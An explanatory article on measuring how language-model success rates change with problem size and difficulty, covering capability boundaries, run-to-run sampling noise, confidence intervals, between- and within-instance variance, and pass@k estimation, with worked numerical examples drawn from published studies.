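# Mapping how often language models succeed as problems change: sampling, capability boundaries and sharp drops

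## Success rates, problem parameters and capability boundaries

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, and people use such models to answer questions, write code and solve puzzles. Researchers usually measure a model's skill by the share of problems it gets right on a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with known answers. They can measure it more finely with problems that can be generated at any size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. An experimenter can set the puzzle with three disks, then four, then ten, and record how often the model solves each version. If the experimenter varies two such quantities, the results form a map, with a boundary between the region where the model almost always succeeds and the region where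 it almost always fails.

Much of the interest in such maps concerns sharp drops. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave four puzzles of increasing size to models trained to reason at length before answering, and reported that accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. Such a drop could come from a limit to what the models can work out, from small errors accumulating over many steps, or from a cap on output length. Telling these explanations apart first requires knowing exactly what a point on the map measures.

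### A small map

A *problem parameter* is a quantity that the experimenter sets when generating problems. Suppose the task is to add a list of whole numbers, and the experimenter varies two parameters, which are the length of the list and the number of digits in each number. The percentages below are invented.

| Digits per number | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers | 40 numbers | 50 numbers |
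|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 90% | 72% | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| 6 | 61% | 39% | 18% | 6% | 1% |

Each combination of parameter values is a *cell*. An *instance* is one problem from a cell, here one list. A *run* is one attempt by the model at one instance, which a checker scores as right or wrong. The *instance success rate*, p(x), is the probability that a run on instance x is right. The *cell success rate*, which the table gives, is the average of p(x) over all the instances the generator could produce in the cell. The *success surface* is the cell success rate as a function of the parameters.

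The *capability boundary* is the set of parameter values at which the surface crosses a stated level, usually 50%. The boundary is at 40 numbers in the top row, 30 in the middle row, and about 15, between two measured cells, in the bottom row. The *transition width* is the range over which success falls from 90% to 10%. It is 20 numbers in the top row and 40 in the middle row. The bottom row starts at 61%, so finding its width would take tests on shorter lists.

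The 50% level is only a convention. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), a study of reasoning failures, places a model on its "capability frontier" wherever accuracy lies between 30% and 90%, and calls this band an ad hoc rule. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses the phrase "capability boundary" in an unrelated sense, to mean the accuracy that models can attain with a given amount of training compute.

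How steep a drop in success rate looks depends on which problem parameter is on the horizontal axis, because one step can add very different amounts of work in different puzzles. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so going from 10 disks to 11 raises the minimum from 1,023 moves to 2,047. In the checker-jumping puzzle that Shojaee and colleagues also used, 2n checkers take at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so going from 10 checkers to 12 raises the minimum only from 35 to 48.

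Cells also differ in how many instances they hold. The standard Tower of Hanoi has a single starting position for each number of disks, so each cell holds one instance, and the 25 samples that Shojaee and colleagues analysed at each size were repeated runs on one problem. A list-addition cell holds many possible lists. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) asked five models of one family to add lists of 2 to 500 numbers. They generated 100 fresh lists at each length and, at each sampling setting, took one answer per list from each model. This design estimates the cell success rate well enough to trace its decline with length, but it gives almost no information about any single list.

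### Why a run is a random event

A language model can give different answers to the same problem. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, yet a commercial service can still give different answers to the same question. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to server load. The number of requests that a server processes together affects the order in which it adds up numbers, which changes the rounding and can change the output.

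Success on an instance is a probability that depends on the instance, the model and the test conditions. *CIRCE Divines LLM Task Complexity from Constraint Structure* (Hong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that a given model's response to a given problem is correct under a fixed "inference protocol", meaning the prompt and the generation settings. The paper estimates this probability from ten responses per problem.

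Test conditions can affect a model's success rate as much as the problem does. One such condition is the *token budget*, the maximum length of output a model may produce in a run. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 200 school mathematics questions. When the model reasoned before answering, with the reasoning and the answer sharing one budget, it got 2% right with 128 tokens, 22% with 256 and 66.5% with 512. With the reasoning mode off, it got 54.5%, 89% and 94% right at the same budgets. Someone who tested only the 128-token reasoning condition might have concluded that the model could not do school mathematics.

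The effect persists at a much larger scale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a capability boundary for cybersecurity tasks, defined as the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task moved this boundary from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours for the leading models.

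Access to tools can also raise or lower success rates. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions in water chemistry, first without help and then with access to a simulator. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 42% to 83.5%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview's score fell from 38.5% to 23.5% because it often used all 24 permitted steps navigating the simulator's output without committing to an answer.

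That fall depends on Zhang and colleagues' rule of counting a missing answer as wrong. In the main setting of *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), raising a model's budget from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens increased its accuracy when invalid outputs counted as errors, but hardly changed it when the researchers excluded them. Shojaee and colleagues kept only samples that followed the requested format, so their accuracies cover only well-formed answers.

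The wording and language of a problem are also parameters. *XLGoBench* (2026) fits a separate curve of accuracy against complexity for each language, so the same task can have its boundary in different places in different languages. The evidence on prompts and temperature is harder to interpret. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), about two thirds of a set of olympiad-style problems were solved under at least one of 16 configurations, but only one or two were solved under all of them. The study attributes this to the match between prompt and temperature, but chance may account for a good part of it. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time would solve it in all of 16 single runs only about 3% of the time, even if the configuration made no difference.

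In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union, advises testers to document sampling settings, reasoning effort, prompts and scoring. It also asks them to record which company served the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers.

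### Two readings of a 50% cell

In the invented map, the cell for 30 four-digit numbers shows a 50% success rate. The model would get this rate if it had an even chance on every list in the cell, but also if it always solved half the lists and never solved the other half, perhaps because some feature of the digits makes it fail.

Suppose a model either has a 50% chance of success on every list, or always succeeds on half the lists and always fails on the rest. If the experimenter generates 100 lists at random and runs the model once on each, the expected result is 50 right answers in both cases, with the same scatter around 50. A second run on each list would distinguish the two cases, but more lists with one run each would not. If the model has a 50% chance on every list, about 50 of the 100 lists will give one right and one wrong answer. If it always succeeds on half and always fails on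 the rest, none will. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 16 models with five runs each on 99 programming problems under two prompts. It finds that two to three runs per problem are enough to estimate the variation between problems and the variation between runs separately.

If answers can be checked reliably, three attempts raise the success rate from 50% to 87.5% in the coin-toss case. In the other case, where the model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, three attempts leave the rate at 50%. It is more useful there to find out what separates the two halves, which means finding a problem parameter missing from the map.

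Hong and colleagues found a real pair of this kind. They gave Qwen3.5-9B two puzzles about the same seven golfers, with the same six clues about their finishing order. One asked who finished last, which a clue states outright, and the other asked who finished second-to-last, which takes a chain of inferences. The model answered the first correctly in all ten attempts and the second in none of ten. On a map whose only parameter was the number of golfers, the two puzzles would share a cell with an average success rate of 50%.

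Most measured collections of problems lie between two extremes, one where the model has the same chance of solving every problem and one where it always solves some problems and never solves the rest. For *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models turn informal descriptions of programming problems into formal specifications, researchers ran GPT-5.3-Codex three times on all 581 problems. It solved 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% of them. At the first extreme, it would have solved about 18% of the problems all three times and 92% at least once. At the second, both figures would have been about 57%. The actual figures were 34.8% and 75.6%. Although the total barely changed between runs, the model solved about 41% of the problems in some runs but not others.

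Models can differ both in how many tasks they solve at least once and in how many they solve every time. *Bank-World* (2026) gave several models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one of its two settings, the model listed as Grok fully passed 22 tasks at least once but none of them all eight times. The model listed as Sol fully passed 14 at least once, including five that it passed all eight times. Grok's broader coverage is useful to someone who can check the work and try again, but much less so to someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

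Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) write in *Blind Spots* that single-attempt rates "conflate tasks a model cannot solve with tasks it solves unreliably". On 100 computer tasks carried out by typed commands, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 42% of the time on a single attempt and solved 85% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Even 32 failures do not prove a task impossible for a model, because a model with a 2% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 32 about half the time.

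### One score, different maps

The fifteen cells of the invented map average 48%. A second, hypothetical model scores 98%, 90%, 50%, 2% and 0% across the five list lengths, whatever the number of digits. It also averages 48%, but its boundary is at 30 numbers in every row. The second model is much the better choice for lists of 20 six-digit numbers, where it scores 90% against the first model's 39%, but it is nearly useless for lists of 40 two-digit numbers, where it scores 2% against 50%. The averages are equal only because of which cells are included. Without the two longest list lengths, the first model averages 68% and the second 79%.

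Published comparisons have the same problem. On the logic problems in *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Qwen3-14B scored above 90% at every level of difficulty, Llama3-8B fell below 30% at the harder levels, and Llama3-70B scored between 30% and 90% from the second level to the fifth. A test at one level could find one model near its ceiling and another near its floor, and would show little about where either model's boundary lies. Models with the same total when using a tool can also differ in how many of those questions they had answered correctly without it. With one version of the simulator tool, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both answered 108 of Zhang and colleagues' 200 questions correctly. Without the tool, GPT-5.1 had answered 46 of its 108 correctly, and GPT-5.2 only 31 of its 108.

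An average also doesn't show how consistent the answers were. NIST, the US standards agency, describes two sets of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies, on each of which the models it tested averaged roughly 83%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* reports that results on any one question varied less from run to run for the table questions than for the fallacy questions, but differed more from one table question to another. NIST also separates accuracy on the particular questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A cell's success rate is the second kind, because it covers every instance the generator could produce, so an estimate of it depends partly on which instances were drawn.

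### Three things called a phase transition

Writers who discuss steep drops often use the physics term "phase transition", which describes changes such as water freezing. They apply it to at least three different things.

The term "phase transition" can describe a change in the problems themselves. In the logic problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of many clauses, each naming three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. Nearly all random formulas with few clauses per variable have a solution, and almost none with many clauses per variable do. Hong and colleagues cite a 1992 finding that random formulas are hardest near a critical ratio of clauses to variables. The switch from solvable to unsolvable is a property of the formulas and does not depend on any language model. It is a phase transition in the strict sense because it becomes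 ever sharper as the number of variables grows.

The term can also describe a steep fall in one model's accuracy as problems get larger, like the "collapse" beyond a "critical threshold" that Shojaee and colleagues report. The Tower of Hanoi has a solution at every size, and nothing about the puzzle changes abruptly at the size where a model starts to fail. Even on 3-SAT the two kinds of change need not coincide, since a model may be accurate on small formulas at the critical ratio and fail on long ones far from it.

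Finally, some authors use the term for a sudden gain in ability as developers train larger models, which others call "emergence". Plots of emergence show model size or the computing power used for training on the horizontal axis, whereas a success map keeps the model fixed and changes the problem.

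## What a given number of runs can show

A drop on a success map is a difference between measured success rates, and chance affects each of them. The meaning of a fall from 60% to 40% depends on how many runs produced each figure and how the experimenter spread those runs over instances. The arithmetic is simplest for a cell with only one instance, such as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks.

### Runs on one instance

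Suppose a model solves an instance with probability p and gets c of n independent runs right. The natural estimate of p is c/n. Over many repeats of the experiment, the estimates would scatter around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the *standard error*. It is largest at p = 50%. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 runs at each puzzle size, which gives a standard error at p = 50% of √(0.25/25) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

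The difference between two such measured success rates is even noisier. If a model scores 60% on 25 runs at one problem size and 40% on 25 runs at the next, the standard error of the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The textbook interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and this formula gives the number of runs needed for a chosen margin. At a success rate of 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires n = 1.96² × 0.25/0.10² = 96.04, so 97 runs, and a margin of 5 points requires 385. Rates near 0% or 100% require fewer runs, such as 139 for a 5-point margin at 10%. Locating the capability boundary is a separate problem because its precision also depends on how steep the surface is.

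The formula for the textbook interval uses c/n in place of the unknown p. When every run fails, c/n and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though 25 failures don't prove that success is impossible.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It keeps every candidate value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, working out the standard error from the candidate and not from the data. Writing p̂ for c/n and z for 1.96, its two ends are

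(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval works directly from binomial probabilities. It discards a candidate p if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. The three methods give these 95% intervals for 25 runs:

| Right answers | Textbook (normal) | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
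| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13.3% | 0% to 13.7% |
| 1 | −3.7% to 11.7% | 0.7% to 19.5% | 0.1% to 20.4% |
| 13 | 32.4% to 71.6% | 33.5% to 70.0% | 31.3% to 72.2% |

When a model fails every run, the runs can only put an upper limit on its success rate. A model with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 25 runs, the bound is 11.3%, so a model that solves a puzzle one time in nine could plausibly fail all 25. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 runs without a success.

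### The dispute over small samples

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of interval matters. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at the AI company Anthropic, recommends the textbook interval for language model evaluations because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Miller also asks researchers to report the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

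Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the textbook interval, which relies on the central limit theorem, for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for smaller ones. They simulated models with known success rates, drew data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The nominal 95% textbook interval contained it 92.5% of the time at 100 questions and less often with smaller sets. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and takes the spread of the resampled averages, also fell short of its target. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely both came close to their targets at every size. The exact interval contained the true rate often enough but was wider than necessary.

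The simulated success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as that Bayesian method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with models that were mostly good or mostly bad, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the textbook ones.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller applies the central limit theorem to evaluations with "a large number of questions", although one worked example has only 164. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size at which the textbook interval becomes safe. They argue that nobody needs one, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code and works just as well in large samples. Their advice is better for success maps, because much of a map lies near 0% or 100% and a typical cell gets tens of runs. A model with a true success rate of 10%, where the transition width ends, has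 a 7% chance of failing all 25 runs, which would give a textbook interval of zero width.

### Several instances with several runs each

Most cells hold many instances, so the experimenter has to choose how many to draw and how often to run the model on each. Suppose the generator supplies m instances at random and the model makes n runs on each. The error of the resulting average depends on two variances. The *between-instance variance*, V_b, is the variance of the success rate p(x) across the cell's instances. The *mean within-instance variance*, V_w, is the average of p(x)(1 − p(x)) over the same instances.

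For a particular instance x, the share of right answers in n runs has variance p(x)(1 − p(x))/n. But x is itself a random draw, which adds the variance of p(x) from instance to instance. The share for a randomly drawn instance therefore has variance V_b + V_w/n. Averaging over m independent instances divides this by m:

variance of the estimated cell success rate = V_b/m + V_w/(mn).

The second term shrinks with the total number of runs, however the experimenter arranges them. Only more instances can shrink the first.

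The two components always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the cell success rate. In a cell with a 50% success rate they add up to 0.25, all of it V_w if the model has an even chance on every instance, and all of it V_b if it always solves half and never solves the rest. Take a cell in between, with V_b = 0.15 and V_w = 0.10, and a budget of 100 runs:

| Instances | Runs on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
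| 100 | 1 | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 2 | 6.3 points |
| 25 | 4 | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 10 | 12.6 points |

Running ten instances ten times each gives a much poorer estimate than running 100 instances once each, because the ten may happen to be easy or hard ones. Applying the one-instance formula to the ten-by-ten data, as if they were 100 independent runs, would give a standard error of about 5 points instead of the correct 12.6.

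With one run per instance, the number of right answers among m freshly drawn instances follows a binomial distribution with success probability μ, however much the instances differ. The Wilson and exact intervals therefore apply to the cell success rate without adjustment.

When no more instances can be added, repeated runs still reduce error, but only up to a limit. With 100 instances and the components above, unlimited runs per instance would reduce the standard error from 5.0 points to 3.9. Miller considers a case in which instance success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that V_b is 1/12 and V_w is 1/6. Two runs per instance cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. These limits vary between models and benchmarks because the components do.

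Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove the variation between runs, because this changes the quantity under study. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. V_w falls to zero, but V_b triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

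### How many runs per instance

The best number of runs per instance depends on what an instance costs. Let a new instance cost C and a run cost r, so that m instances with n runs each cost m(C + nr). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to (V_b + V_w/n)(C + nr). Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on n, namely nrV_b, which grows, and CV_w/n, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives the optimum that Zhou uses:

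n* = √(V_w C / (V_b r)).

For puzzles that a program generates and checks, C is close to zero and one run per instance is best. If an expert has to write and verify each problem for $5 and a run costs 10 cents, then with V_b = 0.15 and V_w = 0.10 the optimum is √(0.667 × 50), or about six runs. The number of runs doesn't have to be exactly optimal, because the variance changes slowly around the optimum. Suppose five runs per problem is ideal at some cost per problem on the programming benchmark that Zhou studied. Five runs would then widen the interval by only 1.3% if problems cost ten times that amount, and by 9% if they cost a tenth of it.

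However many instances are available, separating V_b from V_w takes at least two runs per instance. Suppose a model gets two runs on each of 100 instances, and it solves 40 instances both times, 40 neither time and 20 once. The chance that two runs on an instance disagree is 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), so V_w is about half the share of instances whose runs disagree, or 0.10. The variance of the 100 instance averages is about 0.20. Of that, V_w/2 = 0.05 comes from having only two runs, which leaves 0.15 for V_b. With n runs per instance, the estimate of V_w is the average of p̂(1 − p̂) × n/(n − 1) over the instances, and the estimate of V_b is the variance of the instance averages minus the estimate of V_w divided by n. If V_b is small, its estimate can be negative by chance, in which case analysts set it to zero.

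An experimenter mapping a large region can combine the two designs by running many instances once each in most cells and running each instance a few times in a sample of cells. The formulas assume that runs are independent and have a constant success rate. That would not hold if the provider reused stored answers or changed the model between runs.

### These instances or new ones

The formula with both components applies when estimating how well the model would do on new problems from the same generator. When the goal is to estimate only the average success rate on the m instances at hand, differences in their difficulty add no error, so V_b drops out and the variance is V_w/(mn). In the ten-by-ten example, the standard error is 12.6 points for the cell success rate but only 3.2 points for the average over those ten instances.

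Treating all 100 runs as independent gives 5 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Zhou found the same two errors on the programming benchmark, where the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Which of the two questions applies depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, says that only the given questions matter for a driving-theory test whose questions the authorities publish, or for a famous open problem that somebody wants solved. For most evaluations, Wang argues, people care about the underlying ability, so the choice of test questions has to count as noise. The same is normally true of a success map, because the success surface averages over every instance the generator could produce. The Tower of Hanoi is an exception because each cell has only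 one instance, which makes the two questions the same.

For new instances, the standard error is the standard deviation of the m per-instance averages divided by √m, which already includes both components. With few instances, multiplying it by 1.96 gives too narrow an interval. For ten instances, Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.26. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, which have the same structure as repeated runs on an instance. In small samples, neither the plain normal interval nor one corrected for grouping reached its stated coverage, but the interval from a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group did. For the fixed instances, the standard error is √(V_w/(mn)), and estimating V_w requires at least two runs per instance.

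Comparisons between models can avoid some of this noise. If two models attempt the same instances, the analyst can average the difference in their scores on each instance. An unusually hard draw lowers both models' scores, so its effect largely cancels. Miller recommends this paired analysis wherever it is possible. If the two models' instance success rates have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the between-instance part of the error variance. Neighbouring cells of a map contain different instances, so pairing usually can't reduce the noise in a measured drop from one cell to the next.

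### At least one success in k runs

Repeated runs also show how much a user gains from trying again. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs on an instance is right, averaged over instances. For one instance with a true success rate of p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Replacing p with the observed share of correct runs, c/n, gives estimates that are too low on average. For example, if the true success rate is 10%, pass@10 is 65%, but estimates made this way from ten runs average about 49%.

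An unbiased estimate comes from counting subsets. Out of n runs with c successes, imagine drawing k runs without replacement. The chance that all k are failures is C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for the instance is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

All the runs in a set of k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the fraction of sets with no success has exactly that expected value. With two successes in ten runs and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible sets contain no success, so the estimated chance of at least one success in three runs is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The estimate for the cell is the average over instances. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, credit the formula to Chen and colleagues' 2021 work on code-writing models.

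The pass@k estimate can be unbiased and still very noisy. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, show that when k equals n, its variance on one instance is (1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)²ⁿ. For ten runs at a true success rate of 10%, the standard error is 48 percentage points, against 9.5 for the ordinary success rate. The error is this large because the estimate can only be 0 (no success) or 1 (at least one success). A usable figure therefore needs many instances, or n well above k.

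### What more instances cannot reveal

The formula works only up to k = n, because 100 runs can't be chosen from ten. The results of n runs per instance also don't contain enough information to determine the success rate at larger k. Suppose an experimenter runs every instance twice in each of two cells. In cell A, instance success rates range evenly from 0 to 100%. In cell B, the model can never solve a quarter of the instances, and it solves each of the others two-thirds of the time. In both cells, a third of the instances will show no success, a third one success and a third two successes. Even a million more instances would not distinguish the cells. Yet with 100 attempts per instance, the model would solve 99% of the instances in cell A and only 75% in cell B.

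A third run would distinguish these two cells, since 25% of the instances in A and 28% in B would fail three times. But Singh and Singh prove that for every n there are pairs of distributions that give the same results with n runs per instance and differ in pass@k for any chosen k above n. The chance that j runs on a random instance all succeed is the average of p(x)ʲ. With n runs per instance, the experimenter can estimate this average for j up to n, and the counts of successes give no further information about the distribution. Pass@k depends on the averages up to j = k. Testing more instances makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise, but estimating the later ones takes more runs per instance. In some cases n runs are enough. For example, if two or more runs on the same instance always have the same outcome, however many instances the experimenter tries, every success rate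 must be 0 or 1, and the share of runs that succeed determines the whole distribution.

Singh and Singh measured this gap by using public data with 10,000 runs per problem to work out what an evaluation with fewer runs could have established. Llama-3-70B still fails about 3.1% of problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, after 1,000 attempts at each. With only 16 runs per problem, even unlimited problems of the same kind would narrow this figure only to between 0.003% and 7.6%. With 64 runs, the range would be 3.08% to 3.19%.

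Those ranges assume that the experimenter knows the exact proportions of problems with zero, one, two and more successes. With a realistic number of problems, the upper limit on success usually becomes uninformative. A problem with a success rate of 0.4% fails all of 128 runs about 60% of the time, but has a 98% chance of at least one success in 1,024 runs. A handful of problems with no success in 128 runs might therefore be almost certain to yield one in 1,024, or might never yield one. Pass@128, which the experimenter can measure, is a lower limit on pass@1024, but the upper limit stays near 100%.

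It is even harder to put an upper bound on the share of instances that the model has any chance of solving. One success proves that an instance's success rate is above zero, so the share of instances solved at least once is a lower bound for the instances tested. Failures never prove that an instance is impossible for the model, so without further assumptions the upper bound is 100%.

### Intervals without a model of the success rates

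Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, turns this reasoning into confidence intervals for a fixed set of instances. The method starts with the observed shares of instances that had at least one success, at least two, and so on, for thresholds chosen in advance. For every possible distribution of instance success rates, it calculates the expected shares and how much they would vary if the same instances were run again. It rejects a distribution if any observed share is too far from its expected value. The confidence interval runs from the lowest to the highest value of the quantity of interest among the remaining distributions.

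Like the Wilson interval, the method calculates the expected variation from the candidate, not from the data. This helps most when instances are nearly always or nearly never solved. If half the instances have a success rate of 0 and the other half a rate of 1, every repetition gives identical counts, but a method that treats the instances as fresh random draws would still allow for substantial noise.

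Ye proves that, if the runs are independent, the 95% intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time for any number of instances and runs and any set of success rates. The guarantee holds for many quantities at once, including ones the analyst picks after seeing the data. The bootstrap has no such guarantee. A common version of it had coverage clearly below 95% in 41 of 135 simulated settings with 32, 128 or 512 runs per instance. Each setting had only 15 to 30 repetitions, so this count includes only large shortfalls. The target was a smoothed version of the share of instances with any chance of success. The bootstrap fails there because it treats an instance with no observed successes as certain to fail in every resample, so the spread between resamples doesn't reflect this error.

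The guarantee makes the intervals wider than they need to be. The true distribution fell outside the method's limits in at most 0.2% of simulated data sets, when 5% would have been acceptable. With 30 instances, the interval for that smoothed share was 32 to 39 points wide. An existing method that handles one pre-chosen quantity at a time, and relies on large samples, gave narrower intervals at 32 runs per instance. Ye's intervals also describe only the instances tested. Extending them to new instances requires an extra margin that removes their advantage over older methods, and this limits their use for success maps.

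Ye used the method to compare a small reasoning model before and after further training by reinforcement learning, with 128 runs on each of 1,060 mathematics problems. The share of problems that the model solved at least half the time was between 57% and 65% before the training and between 67% and 72% after it, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. For pass@1024, the intervals were 88.5% to 100% before and 86.5% to 99.6% after, too wide to show whether the training changed it. The counts came from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), which compared the same two models problem by problem for k up to 128. The training improved pass@k for k up to 10 and worsened it for k from 61 to 128.

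### Extrapolating with a model

Forecasting pass@k far beyond n requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed. An older approach fits a straight line to log pass@k against log k and extends it to larger k. Kazdan and colleagues object that the fitted points all come from the same runs and differ in precision, and that power laws often hold only for large k. In their tests, the extended lines sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

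They assume instead that the success rates of individual problems follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. They choose the parameters that make the observed success counts most probable, and calculate pass@k from the fitted curve. They also give each further run to the problem with the fewest successes so far, since the hardest problems determine pass@k when k is large. On programming problems, mathematics problems and attempts to elicit harmful answers, their forecasts for k up to 1,000 came closer to the results of 10,000 runs per problem than the earlier methods did.

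The forecast's accuracy depends on the real distribution having a beta shape, and Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited runs would not make the forecast correct if the shape is different. Singh and Singh found such a case in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the earlier tests had not included. Llama-3-70B solved one of the 127 problems 13 times in 10,000 runs and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A beta curve fitted to 64 runs per problem, without the adaptive allocation, predicted that the model would fail 0.001% of problems after 1,000 attempts, but the figure estimated from the 10,000 runs was about 0.2%. On MATH, the same approach instead overstated the remaining failures, by 33% for the smaller Llama model and 43% for the larger.

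Using a beta curve also means assuming that practically no instance is impossible for the model, so the forecast of pass@k always approaches 100% as k grows. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Llama-3-70B failed 87 of 140 problems in all 10,000 runs.

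## How much success rates vary in repeated-run studies

The formulas for planning runs use the between-instance variance V_b and the mean within-instance variance V_w, which can only be measured by experiment. Their ratio determines whether repeated runs are worth doing, and it varies a lot between benchmarks.

### Five runs on each of 99 programming problems

In Zhou's study, 16 models attempted the newest public problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website, using two prompts. LeetCode scored the programs by running them against hidden tests.

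Repetition shrinks only the V_w part of the error, so unlimited runs would divide the variance of a score by 1 + V_w/V_b, a factor Zhou calls the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34 across the 14 models with consistent settings. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The narrowing ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. At the median ratio, five runs per problem would narrow the interval by about 11%, while one run on each of five times as many problems would narrow it by 55%.

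Repeating runs adds so little because each model nearly always passed or nearly always failed most problems. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, whereas only a third would have if success rates had been spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Repetition therefore helps mainly on the remaining fifth of the benchmark.

The choice of problems also made most of the ranking uncertain. Zhou used the same problems to compare each model with the one ranked just below it. Even with five runs per problem, 12 of the 15 pairs were too close to separate at the 95% level.

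The ceiling was nearly the same for both prompts. Temperature is a bigger concern, because Zhou set it to 0.3 for most models, below the 0.6 to 1.0 that is common in work on pass@k. V_w shrinks towards zero as the temperature does, so the same models might well show a higher ceiling at ordinary settings. The judge, however, inflated the measured V_w, because about 7% of runs exceeded the time limit, and identical code can pass on one submission and time out on the next.

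### Comparing two models on the same questions

Wang found that a model's sampling usually adds more noise than the choice of questions to the measured difference between two models that answer the same questions. This appears to conflict with the previous finding because pairing the models cancels much of the between-question variance but none of the sampling variance, since each model's answers vary independently.

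Wang works through the gains for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with two typical models that score about 50%:

| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
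| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging each help a little alone and a lot together, since each removes the noise that the other leaves.

On MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), with about 1,000 answers per model and question, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from sampling. It was only about a sixth of the sampling error when two training runs that started from the same model were compared on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. The paired difference between those two runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive checkpoints (saved versions of the model). On CRUXEval, a benchmark on understanding short programs, sampling caused most of the noise at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of questions caused most of it at 0.2, although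 the total was similar.

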